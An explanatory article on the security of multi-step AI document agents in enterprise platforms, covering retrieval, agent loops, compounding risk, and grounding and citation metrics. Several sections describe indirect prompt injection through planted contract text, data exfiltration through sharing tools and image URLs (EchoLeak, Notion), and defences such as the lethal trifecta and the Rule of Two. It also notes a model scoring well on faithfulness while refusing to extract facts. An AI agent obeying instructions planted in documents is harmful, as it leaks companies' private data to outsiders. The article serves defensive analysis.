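# Safety of multi-step AI agents that work on enterprise documents

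## How document assistants and document agents work

A document agent is a language model that plans and carries out several searches, readings and actions on a company's files to complete one request. A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Conventional software around the model fetches the files and executes its commands. Microsoft, Google and Box, which store documents for businesses, now sell such agents. Document agents grew out of the single-turn assistant, a simpler design that runs one fixed search, writes one answer and takes no further action. Either design can give an answer that the company's own files contradict. An agent can also send, change or share things, so its mistakes can affect more than the answer the user sees.

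An employee in a purchasing department might ask an AI system to compare the renewal terms of the company's forty supplier contracts, draft a memo on the results and share it with the finance team. An assistant and an agent both begin by searching for text in the same way, but they then handle the request very differently.

### Finding the right passages

The model cannot answer the employee from what it learned in training. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that join search to language models, notes that a model's knowledge is fixed when training ends, and a company's private contracts were probably never part of it. The software also cannot give the model every file. The model works from its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, and a context has a maximum length. Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data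 across all customers and gains 10 billion new files a week, according to *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026). The software therefore uses retrieval, which means finding the stored passages that best match a query and placing them in the model's context. Engineers call the combination of retrieval and a language model retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each file into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. The passages often overlap so that a clause cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. A second, smaller model then converts each passage into an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, even when the texts share no words.

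When a query arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software compares the query's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products; the bottom line divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. With two numbers per vector, a query at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (8, 6) also scores 0.96, because only direction counts. A passage at (4, −3) is at a right angle to the query and scores 0. The software ranks the passages by score and keeps the top *k*, perhaps ten. A high score means that two texts are about similar things, but doesn't show whether the passage is true or still in force.

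Commercial systems combine vector search with older methods such as keyword matching. In its documentation on semantic indexing, Microsoft describes a search by "vector distance or similarity" that runs alongside keyword matching. When a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, for example, the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed". Microsoft also ranks results by signals about the user and the user's close colleagues, so two people who type the same question may get different passages.

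Users may also get different passages because they hold different access rights. Permission trimming removes from search results every item the requesting user is not allowed to open. Microsoft builds one index for the whole organisation but, according to its documentation, shows a result only to users who already have access to the file.

### One retrieval, one answer

A single-turn assistant combines its maker's standing instructions, the employee's request and the top passages into one long text, and the model writes an answer as the continuation of that text. In Microsoft's account of a Copilot request, the app sends the prompt to Copilot, which consults the index and adds what it finds. The language model then responds, and Copilot consults the index again for post-processing before it returns the response.

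This works poorly for the supplier contracts. If each of the forty contracts has thirty pages, or about sixty passages, there are about 2,400 passages in total, and the model receives only ten. Those ten come from at most ten contracts, and from fewer if one contract has several passages about renewal. The assistant compares the contracts using only those passages and writes a memo in the chat window. The employee has to notice that at least thirty contracts are missing, look them up, paste the memo into a file and share it.

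A larger *k* would bring in more contracts but would not fix a second weakness. All the passages come from one query, which the software ran before the model had read anything. If a contract refers to an amendment under a different title, the system does not then search for the amendment. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives a similar example from Google. A user asks for the specifications of the server in a certain project, but the project's documents contain only the server's ID. A one-pass system never uses that ID to search the database that contains the specifications.

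### The agent's loop

A document agent fixes this by searching in a loop. The model plans, searches, reads the results, and assesses whether it needs more, then either searches again or starts writing. Mishra and colleagues trace the pattern to ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions such as search queries, so each result can guide the next step.

They also set the loop out formally. At step *t* the system holds a working memory Mₜ, which starts with the user's request. The model selects its next action aₜ with a probability π(aₜ | Mₜ) that depends on that memory. It can retrieve, reason, use a tool or stop. The result oₜ joins the memory:

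Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}

When the model selects "stop", it generates the final answer from everything in the memory. A cap on the number of steps keeps the loop from running indefinitely. A single-turn assistant answers from the request and one fixed set of passages. On this definition, a system is an agent if the model controls what happens next, so adding a search engine is not enough to make it one. Unlike the formula, real systems summarise or discard part of the memory when a long task outgrows the context.

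The model can act only by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs, such as a file search with the words "renewal amendment". Software outside the model recognises the call, runs the function and adds the result to the model's context. Searching, opening a file, sending an email and changing who can read a folder all work this way.

For the supplier contracts, a run might go as follows:

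1. The agent writes a plan: find the contracts, take the renewal date, notice period and price terms from each, compare them, draft the memo, share it.
2. It lists the files in the suppliers folder and gets thirty-eight contracts. The request mentioned forty, so it searches the employee's mail and finds the other two as attachments.
3. It opens the forty contracts one at a time and adds a row to its notes for each.
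4. One renewal clause refers to a later amendment. The agent searches for the amendment, opens it and corrects the row.
5. With no gaps left in its notes, it writes the memo as a new file.
6. It calls the sharing function with the finance team's address, and stops.

The agent makes forty-six tool calls in total, while the assistant made one retrieval. The memo depends as much on the agent's notes as on the contracts.

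Much depends on when the agent judges that it has enough information to answer. Rashtchian and Juan describe a system in which a planner picks the databases to search and a rewriter breaks the request into simple queries. A separate "sufficient context" component then checks whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question, by comparing the request, the retrieved snippets and a rough draft. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the component reports the gap and proposes a search for "rashes" or "adverse events". The second search finds the missing record.

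Google tested the design on 824 questions over 2,676 PDF documents. With three irrelevant collections mixed in, the system answered 90.1% correctly, and Google claims it improves accuracy by up to 34% over standard RAG on tests of factual questions. Google produced these figures itself, and a language model graded the answers. The sample question is about the running times of two television finales, which is quite unlike a question about contract clauses, and the test didn't involve actions such as sharing a file.

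The loop also creates an opening for attackers. Everything the agent reads is added to the context it uses to choose its next action, including text written by outsiders, such as a supplier's contract. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in a document, email or web page, and the model follows them when it reads the text. The attacker's aim is often exfiltration, which means sending data outside the organisation to someone not entitled to it.

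### Three platforms

Microsoft 365 Copilot, called Microsoft Copilot in Microsoft's latest announcements, can search a user's mailbox, Word, PowerPoint, PDF and OneNote files, SharePoint pages, and data that a company connects from other sources. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* describes its Copilot Chat mode as "single-step" help that takes seconds to minutes, and its Cowork mode as multi-step work that takes minutes to hours. Cowork became available worldwide on 16 June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). It can search the organisation, create documents, send emails, post in Teams and run a request on a schedule. It cannot delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint, and it cannot read encrypted files even if the user can. It requests approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email, but the user can turn off these requests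 for similar actions in the same conversation.

The modes have since become harder for users to tell apart. Since November 2026, Chat and Cowork have shared a starting page called Home, where the software may suggest moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork. For customers in Microsoft's early-access programme, Cowork can also split a task among several models that work side by side, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026). In the same announcement, Microsoft lists checking a stack of agreements against a legal team's standard terms among Cowork's uses, and claims that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use the product. That figure counts companies and doesn't measure how many employees use Cowork or how often its work is right.

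A third mode, Autopilot, began reaching early-access customers on 17 November. It can watch Teams channels and follow up on emails without being asked. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026) reports that each Autopilot has its own identity in the company's systems and a named person responsible for it.

Google's counterpart, Gemini Enterprise, uses data that a company connects to it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise concepts* distinguishes three features: an assistant, which answers from the connected data with citations; "actions", which let the software create or change records if the company enables them; and agents, which automate multi-step processes. Google Cloud lists actions for Google Drive that cover most of the supplier-contract task, including searching for files, reading them, creating a new one and sharing it. The software can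 also update files and move them to the trash. Drive makes only the first 1 MB of a file's text searchable and does not index PDFs of more than 80 pages, so a search can miss a long contract that the employee is allowed to open. The multi-part system that Rashtchian and Juan describe is a public preview on Google's Agent Platform, which is separate from the Gemini Enterprise app, and its test results do not apply to the app.

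The file storage company Box launched the Box Agent in April 2026. According to the launch text, the agent runs a loop by default, in which it breaks a request into a visible to-do list, selects tools, and combines what it finds into a finished piece of work with links to the source documents. Box's user guide says the agent searches all the content the user can access unless the user narrows the sources. Standard Mode is for everyday questions and summaries, while Pro Mode uses more capable models for planning and execution. Expanded Mode raises the context to 4 million tokens (words or fragments of words). Forty contracts of thirty pages come to about 800,000 tokens, so by Box's figure they would all fit at once, though the model may not use every clause.

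Box gives reviewing a supplier's contract against company policy as a typical use. The agent's ability to create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files was still in beta at launch, according to Techzine's *Box Agent now generally available for enterprise content*. The launch text describes drafting and saving files but not sharing them with colleagues, so the employee would apparently have to share the memo by hand.

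The platforms also connect to one another. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* (2026) record that Gemini Enterprise has offered file sharing in Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint, in preview, since 18 September. Box lets outside agents access its storage through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tool calls. Box's *Give an AI agent secure, permission-aware access to enterprise documents* specifies that such an agent acts as the authenticated user or application, within existing permissions. Box's launch text anticipates a Microsoft Copilot agent that calls the Box Agent for material and writes the finished proposal back into Box. One employee's request would then set two companies' agents to work on the same files.

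## What changes for security when the assistant takes many steps

The agent made forty-six tool calls on the supplier contracts, while the assistant made one retrieval, and so they differ in five ways that matter for security. Some of these differences bring risks that a single-turn assistant never had, and others worsen problems that chatbots already had in 2024.

### Five differences

A multi-step agent reads far more text written by outsiders than an assistant that answers from a single search. To get a planted sentence into the ten passages that the search returns, an attacker has to guess what employees will ask and write something that resembles the question. The attacker doesn't have to do this if an agent opens every file in the folder. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, list a "malicious content provider" among the attackers that agents face, and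 note that this person need not be a user of the system. They recommend treating web pages, uploads and emails as hostile, in contrast to vetted collections behind access controls. A folder of supplier contracts fits neither category well, because only employees can open it but outsiders wrote much of its content.

The model in an agent also chooses what to read next, and each new query depends on what it has read so far, which Mishra and colleagues treat as a defining property of such systems. The contracts can therefore influence an agent's later searches, whereas they can't alter the assistant's single search. In the supplier task, this led the agent to the amendment. But a supplier could also write that the renewal price "shall be read together with the buyer's approved budget", and an agent trying to complete its notes might then search for the budget, which the employee never mentioned.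 A filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably let the clause through, because it looks like ordinary contract language and contains no command. One document could thus widen the search from supplier contracts to anything the employee has permission to open.

Earlier output becomes later input. In their formal model of the loop, Mishra and colleagues add the agent's own conclusions to its working memory in the same way as retrieved passages. If a reasoning step at time *t* produces the conclusion cₜ, the update is

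Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {cₜ}

This operation does not distinguish a sentence in a signed contract from the model's guess about that sentence. If the agent records a notice period of ninety days when the contract's is thirty, the memo will probably contain the same error.

Some of this material remains after the task ends. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify attacks by where they persist. Malicious instructions in a prompt or document last for the session, while false entries in an agent's long-term memory or in the search index remain for later sessions. The memo is also a new file in the company's storage, so if another employee asks about notice periods next year, the search may return the memo ahead of the contract.

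An agent can write, send, share or delete. Box's *Securing AI agents*, an interview with the company's security chief, Heather Ceylan, contrasts an assistant, whose error is just a bad answer, with an agent, whose error triggers an action or starts a workflow. In Ceylan's example, which is close to the supplier task, a vendor contract ends with instructions to forward every contract in the folder to an outside address. The agent could comply without breaking into anything, because the employee has the right to share these files and the sharing function accepts the call whether the address belongs to the finance team or to a stranger. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

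Few of an agent's actions are irreversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers 998,481 tool calls by its customers' software and classes 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A Claude model classified the calls. Nearly half came from software engineering, so the share in document work could be quite different. In the supplier task, one of the 46 calls shares the memo. The employee can withdraw access afterwards, but that does not undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read it.

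Finally, people see fewer of the intermediate steps. An employee who uses the assistant can check its ten passages in a few minutes and does every later step themselves. An employee who uses the agent sees a finished memo and perhaps a request to approve sharing it. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The company says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time when they had fewer than 50 sessions of experience, and over 40% of the time by 750 sessions.

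Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation is reasonable for a programmer with the agent's output on the screen, but less so for a purchasing employee who asks for a memo and goes to a meeting.

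### How small risks add up

More steps also mean more chances for something to go wrong, and a simple formula shows how fast the chances add up. Suppose that every step has the same small probability *p* of a bad event, such as a misread clause or an obeyed instruction from a stranger. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. A single step goes well with probability 1 − *p*. Two steps both go well with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* steps with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one bad event is whatever remains:

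P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one bad step is about 5% over five steps, 37% over the forty-six calls of the supplier task, and 63% over a hundred steps. To keep the supplier task's total risk to 1%, *p* would have to fall to about 0.02%, or one bad step in roughly 4,600.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the comparison unfairly favors the assistant because it ignores mistakes by the employee, who still does most of the work. The formula also depends on assumptions that don't hold for real agents.

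Steps in a real run are linked. If thirty contracts follow one template with an odd phrase for the notice period, a model that misreads the phrase once will probably misread it thirty times. If all steps went wrong together or not at all, the chance of at least one bad event would stay at 1% for any number of steps, though a run that went wrong would have an error at every step. If two bad events never occurred in the same run, the chance would be *n* × *p*, which is 46% for the supplier task. Every other pattern of dependence gives a figure between 1% and 46%, and the 37% for independent steps is near the top of that range. An early error does more harm if it spoils later work, as when the wrong notice period is copied into the memo, but this doesn't raise the chance of at least one error.

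*p* is not constant either. People who approve an agent's actions one by one may pay less attention as the requests pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment on this. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

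This decline adds less to the total risk than it appears to. If dangerous requests arrive at a constant rate, the share that gets past the reviewer rises from 83% to 95%, so *p* grows by about a seventh. Reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start, which matters much more than the later fatigue. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing these requests with its own automatic check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing at stake, and they might have looked harder at a request to send their employer's contracts to someone outside the company.

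The formula also fails for attackers, because they can choose which step to target. A supplier who plants an instruction in a contract concentrates the risk in the step that opens it, and the other forty-five hardly matter. The supplier can also buy a subscription to the same product and test the text beforehand, rewriting it until it works. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts by the software developer who coined that term, argues that 99% is a failing grade in security, since a motivated attacker will find the gap. He cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but for most of them the rate rose above 90% when the attackers could adapt their methods to the defence. A defence that stops 99 out of 100 known attacks therefore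 doesn't give a *p* of 1% against someone who can try new ones. The number of steps still matters, mainly because each additional file is another place to hide the text.

Later steps can also catch errors, and this works in the agent's favour. An agent can discard poor results and try a new query, as Mishra and colleagues point out, and in the supplier task it corrected its notes once it had found the amendment. If later steps catch a share *r* of all bad events before they do harm, the formula becomes

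P(at least one uncaught) = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *r* at 80%, the risk for forty-six calls falls from 37% to about 9%. Agents can also stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company warns that it may not stop at the right moments. But *r* varies by type of error, since a later step can repair a row in the notes but cannot recall an email. If the same model checks the work, it may misread the clause the same way twice, and an instruction that already controls the agent can also control the check.

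The formula is best understood as a good reason to expect more accidents in long tasks, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many. For deliberate attacks, it is more useful to know whether an attacker who controls the agent could do anything valuable with it.

### Willison's three-part test

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a yes-or-no test for whether an agent is in danger. It is if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can then trick the agent into fetching the private data and sending it to them. Willison argues that this is possible because language models follow instructions in the text they receive and cannot reliably judge those instructions by their source, since all the text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens.

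The agent in the supplier task meets all three conditions. It has access to private data because it can search the employee's mail and files. It could hardly do the job without that access, and Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common reasons to give a model tools.

The assistant also reads untrusted content. This includes contracts that the company's lawyers negotiated and signed, because lawyers read for legal meaning and may never see white text on a white background or an annex that arrived after signature. Two of the forty contracts came from email attachments, which anyone who knows the employee's address can send.

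The third condition is the hardest to check, because the ways an agent can send data out are not always obvious. The sharing function is an obvious one, but Willison also counts any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, and any link that a user might click. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes an attack on the note-taking service Notion in which hidden text in a PDF led the agent to put a company's client data into a web address and pass that address to its own web search tool. A company can also meet all three conditions by accident when it connects tools from different makers that each looked harmless alone. Willison considers this the main danger of the Model Context Protocol, which Box also uses.

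People often complain that almost every useful document agent fails the test. That is roughly true, and Willison would accept it. The test shows that an attack is possible but doesn't estimate how often one would succeed, and Willison claims only a "very good chance" that a model will obey. A company could decide that the hours saved are worth a small chance of leaking supplier prices. But it would need to estimate that chance, and the experiments by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues show how misleading testing with known attacks can be.

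More seriously, the test covers only data theft. An agent with no way to send anything out could still follow instructions in a document to overwrite the contracts folder or put a false price in the memo. Willison acknowledged this gap when Meta published a broader rule.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes its form from an older rule for browser programmers. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, from the open-source project behind Google Chrome, tells them to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

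- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, for instance by overwriting a file. This and "sensitive systems", which extends the second property beyond data, are the main additions to Willison's test. A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent must not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must supervise it.

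The parallel with Chromium is imperfect because a browser programmer can often switch to a safer language without users noticing, whereas users want every property on Meta's list from the agent. In the supplier task, the contracts are both untrustworthy inputs and private data, so an agent denied either could not open them. The remaining option is to restrict the agent's power to act. The agent would read everything and draft the memo, and a person would approve the sharing.

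Meta assumes that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and it explicitly intends the rule to last only until someone can. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on a security blog, welcomes this admission. It says that AI laboratories and app developers were calling the problem fixable a few months earlier, and that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still were. If they are right, the rule will forbid combinations that have become safe, but if they are wrong, a company that relies on detection has no other defence.

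The next premise is that a serious attack needs a complete chain, in which hostile text enters, reaches something valuable and then has an effect outside, so removing any link makes the worst outcomes impossible. Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things as "safe", but Willison objected that this pair can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems may write and communicate freely only in places such as a sealed test environment. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

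The reply preserves the rule but makes it less simple. For a document agent, a folder that colleagues rely on is surely a system that matters, so an agent with permission to write there has both the second and third properties. The only property it can still give up is reading outside text. Strictly speaking, even saving the draft memo changes state, and a company has to decide whether a draft that nobody else can see should count.

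The rule also assumes that a new session is a clean start. The context is empty again, but the files keep what earlier sessions wrote. Suppose an agent reads a hostile contract on Monday and copies part of it into a memo under the employee's name. On Tuesday, a second agent opens the memo. This agent reads only documents by colleagues and is therefore allowed to act on private data without supervision. Meta suggests that this kind of agent filter sources by their chain of authorship, but the filter would catch the memo only if it recorded what the first agent had read as well as whose name was on the file.

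The last safeguard is human supervision, but Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly. Anthropic's testers did so in 86% of cases. Even restricting an agent to trusted recipients can fail. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and that images in those emails could send data to an attacker when the user opened them. Meta also acknowledges that the rule is poorly suited to background processes, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Microsoft's Autopilot, which follows up on emails without a prompt, is one such process.

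Meta claims only that the rule addresses the most severe consequences of prompt injection. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or false statements in its answers that result from injected instructions. An agent could follow the rule exactly and still deliver a memo with the wrong notice periods.

### A leak in a single turn

Researchers have shown that a system with no power to act can still leak data, though Box's contrast between a bad answer and a harmful action suggests it cannot. Willison's list of products with this weakness in 2024 includes Google's NotebookLM, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. His *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* explains a later case in which an innocuous question led Microsoft 365 Copilot to retrieve an attacker's email, and the answer carried private data out in the address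 of an image.

In that case, the model only wrote an answer. The software that displayed the answer contacted a server outside the company when it tried to load the image. All three of Willison's conditions were present after a single retrieval, because data could leave through the display software. The system could also communicate externally under Meta's definition. Both tests correctly classify it as dangerous because they are based on what the whole product can do, regardless of how many steps it takes. A company that divided its tools into "assistants" and "agents" and reviewed only the agents would have missed the danger.

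Agents still put more data at risk than single-turn assistants. In a single-turn assistant, the attacker's text can reach only what is already in the context, namely the retrieved passages and the conversation so far, while an agent can search for more. Agents are also harder to fix without making them less useful. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route the data took out. A chatbot that no longer loads images from unknown servers is about as useful as before, but an agent that can no longer share or send files has lost part of what the customer paid for.

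### New risks and larger ones

Dehghantanha and Homayoun claim that agents have a "qualitatively different attack surface" from earlier applications of language models, because they make their own decisions, keep information over time and use tools directly. This claim is too broad for comparing multi-step assistants with single-turn ones, because the survey also covers systems that retrieve outside documents and excludes only question-answering without tools or external content. Of the eight attack routes in its table, at least three would work against a single-turn assistant: instructions hidden in content, a poisoned index, and retrieval from unvetted sources.

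Two risks seem new in kind. An outsider's document can direct the agent's later searches, while an assistant makes no later searches. The agent can also change the company's files and access rights, so an attacker can use it to damage records that an assistant could at worst misreport.

Exposure to outside text and data theft are older problems that grow with every file the agent opens. The accumulation of errors predates AI assistants, since an employee who works through forty contracts by hand also accumulates them. Reuse of earlier output is only partly new. Employees already paste assistants' answers into files that later searches find, but they can read the text before saving it. An agent saves its output directly and may rely on it a moment later.

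Oversight is only partly lost as long as a person starts each task and looks at the result. The loss is different in kind when a company lets an agent run on a schedule or respond to incoming mail by itself. A supplier's email could then trigger a search, a new document and a message to a third party before any employee knew a task had begun.

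## What grounding is meant to guarantee

An employee who sees none of an agent's intermediate steps needs another reason to trust the finished memo. Vendors usually offer grounding, which means making the model answer from retrieved passages instead of from what it learned in training. Rashtchian and Juan, for instance, promise answers that are "auditable, traceable, and grounded". Grounding reduces invented answers, but even when perfect it guarantees only one of the three things that make an answer correct.

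### Three premises

The argument for trusting a grounded answer has three premises:

1. The search found the passages that settle the question.
2. The answer follows from those passages.
3. The passages are true and still in force.

If all three premises hold, the answer is correct. Groundedness, the degree to which an answer's claims follow from the supplied passages, concerns only the second premise. A memo can be perfectly grounded in a contract that expired last year, or in only ten of the company's forty contracts.

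Some arithmetic shows how little a better-grounded model can do about the rest. Let F mean that the search finds the right passages, G that the answer follows from them, and T that they are true. The chance that all three hold is

P(F and G and T) = P(F) × P(G | F) × P(T | F and G)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose the search succeeds for 90% of questions, the answer follows from the passages in 95% of those cases, and the passages are true in 98% of what remains. The product is about 84%. A model that never strayed from its passages would raise it to 88%, and any further gain would have to come from better search or better files. These percentages are invented, and the real share of correct answers could be higher because a model is sometimes right by luck or from memory. But a vendor that publishes only a groundedness score has published only the middle factor.

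### Five properties that fail separately

Evaluators distinguish groundedness from correctness, sufficient context, citation support and willingness to decline. Each of these properties can fail while the others hold. In the cases below, an employee asks how much notice the company must give to end a supplier contract, and the right answer is thirty days.

| Property | Test | A case where only this property fails |
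|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does every claim follow from the passages supplied? | The system reports thirty days, links to the contract and adds that Danish law governs it. The model inferred this from the supplier's address. The contract does specify Danish law, but on a page that the search did not return. |
| Correctness | Is the answer true? | The retrieved clause sets ninety days. A later amendment, which nobody filed, cut this to thirty. The system answers "ninety days" and cites the clause. |
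| Sufficient context | Do the passages contain enough information to answer? | The employee also asks for the renewal price, which is in none of the passages. The system reports thirty days and adds that it could not find the price. |
| Citation support | Do the cited sources support the claims? | The system takes "thirty days" from the right contract but links to a different supplier's. |
| Willingness to decline | Does the system decline when it lacks evidence, and only then? | The retrieved clause sets thirty days. The system replies that it could not find a notice period. |

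Measuring groundedness alone would miss the needless refusal in the last row, because a refusal makes no unsupported claims. A system that refused every question would get a perfect score. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a study of how models find facts in long texts, calls this "faithfulness masking". When the researchers instructed ChatGPT-5-mini not to make anything up, its faithfulness scores became nearly perfect in the same tests where it had stopped extracting the facts. They recommend reading such scores only alongside a measure of how many facts the model found.

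### From question to checked answer

A system with all the usual safeguards first retrieves passages and then tests whether they are sufficient. Google's test comes from Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, who define it for a question Q and a context C:

(Q, C) has sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow A′ to be false, because a working system has no answer key to compare against. An expired contract with a clear notice clause would therefore pass.

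Under this definition, the model may combine facts but not supply a missing one. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context contains only "Ali lives in Paris", which is insufficient because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Contradictory context is also insufficient, so two copies of a contract with different notice periods would be insufficient unless something in them showed which one applied.

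A language model can apply this test fairly well. Human experts labelled 115 question-context pairs. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of their labels. At that rate it would misjudge about three of the forty supplier contracts, though the sample was small and consisted of general-knowledge questions.

If the context is insufficient, the system can search again, as the agent did when a renewal clause mentioned an amendment. If further searches fail, it should decline to answer, at least for the part of the question the context doesn't cover. Once the context is sufficient, the model writes its answer and cites a source for each claim.

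The last stage is an entailment check. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. "Either party may terminate on thirty days' written notice" entails that the buyer can leave on thirty days' written notice, but not that an email counts as written notice. This check starts from a particular answer, whereas the sufficiency test only requires that some answer exist.

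Software first splits the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked independently. "Notice is thirty days and the price rises 3% a year" contains two claims. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of questions about places, then sorts each claim by whether it came from the supplied text and whether it is right. The four resulting classes are faithful use of the text, misreading of the text, correct outside knowledge, and invention. They need different remedies. If a company's agent often turns "thirty days" into "thirty working days", it is misreading the text, and stricter instructions to stick to the sources won't fix that.

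For an agent, grounding also depends on which text the claims are checked against. A sentence in the memo may follow from the agent's notes even if the notes misstate the contract. *GRACE* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a benchmark that tests each reasoning step against the source text, on the grounds that most earlier methods examined only a model's conclusions.

Even a check against the original passages needs a complete record of what the agent read. *MuninAI* (2026) presents a research agent that gathers 26 to 38 passages per question. In an early evaluation, the logs left out passages from two stages of the search, so the model acting as judge couldn't verify claims that came from those passages. The evaluation found no difference in faithfulness between the agent and a simpler system in three separate runs.

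### A check by word matching

Entailment checks usually rely on a second language model, which also makes mistakes. In *EvidenT*, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a method from the financial data company Bloomberg that costs less to use. They had run a one-month pilot in which 55 employees put about 4,000 questions to a standard retrieval assistant. The assistant sometimes produced links to pages it had not retrieved. Other citations led to real documents that didn't contain the cited material, or to long documents in which the user couldn't find the relevant lines.

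In EvidenT, the model first copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents. Conventional software then compares each copied passage *p* with its cited document *d*, using every run of five consecutive words:

overlap(*p*, *d*) = (five-word runs in *p* that also occur in *d*) / (all five-word runs in *p*)

The software keeps a passage if the overlap is above 0.7 and trims it to the matching part if the overlap is lower but not zero. If nothing matches, the software searches the other retrieved documents, corrects the citation if one of them matches, and otherwise drops the passage. A second model call writes the answer from the remaining passages.

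Kabra and colleagues tested this on about 500 employee questions with two sizes of Meta's Llama model. With ordinary prompting for citations, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger model's linked to a page outside the retrieved set. With EvidenT, none did. The share of answers that cited at least one document chosen by in-house experts rose from 52% to 77% for the smaller model and from 73% to 93% for the larger. The paper's headline average gain of 29% matches only the larger model's relative increase over two prompting methods; the smaller model gained more. Average response time rose from about ten seconds to twelve.

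These are good results for the problem Bloomberg had, but the expert-document measure, which Kabra and colleagues call "groundedness", is much weaker than what the term usually means. An answer with one good citation and five invented claims would pass.

Word matching can also miss a small but important change. A fifty-word clause contains 46 runs of five consecutive words. If the model replaced "thirty" with "ninety" in the middle, five runs would no longer match. The overlap would still be 41/46, or 0.89, so the software would keep the altered clause. Models copy text very accurately, so this should be rare, but a contract's meaning often depends on a single number. Kabra and colleagues designed the method for answers that stay close to the source wording, not for synthesis, so it isn't suited to a memo that compares forty contracts.

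### Citation recall and precision

Two standard measures summarise how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

Suppose the supplier memo makes ten claims that all need a citation. Eight have one citation each and two have none. A checker opens the eight sources and finds that six support their claims.

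citation recall = 6/10 = 60%

citation precision = 6/8 = 75%

The two uncited claims lower recall but not precision, so a system could reach 100% precision by citing only its highest-confidence claim. Reporting recall as well would expose this, because recall would be 10%. However, the system could still raise both figures to 100% by deleting the four unsupported claims, even if they included the notice periods that the employee had asked for.

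Citation recall counts only the claims a system makes, unlike recall in search engineering, which usually means the share of relevant items that a search found. A memo that covered only ten of the forty contracts with perfect citations would score 100% on both measures, and so would one that accurately quoted forty expired contracts.

### When the evidence is missing

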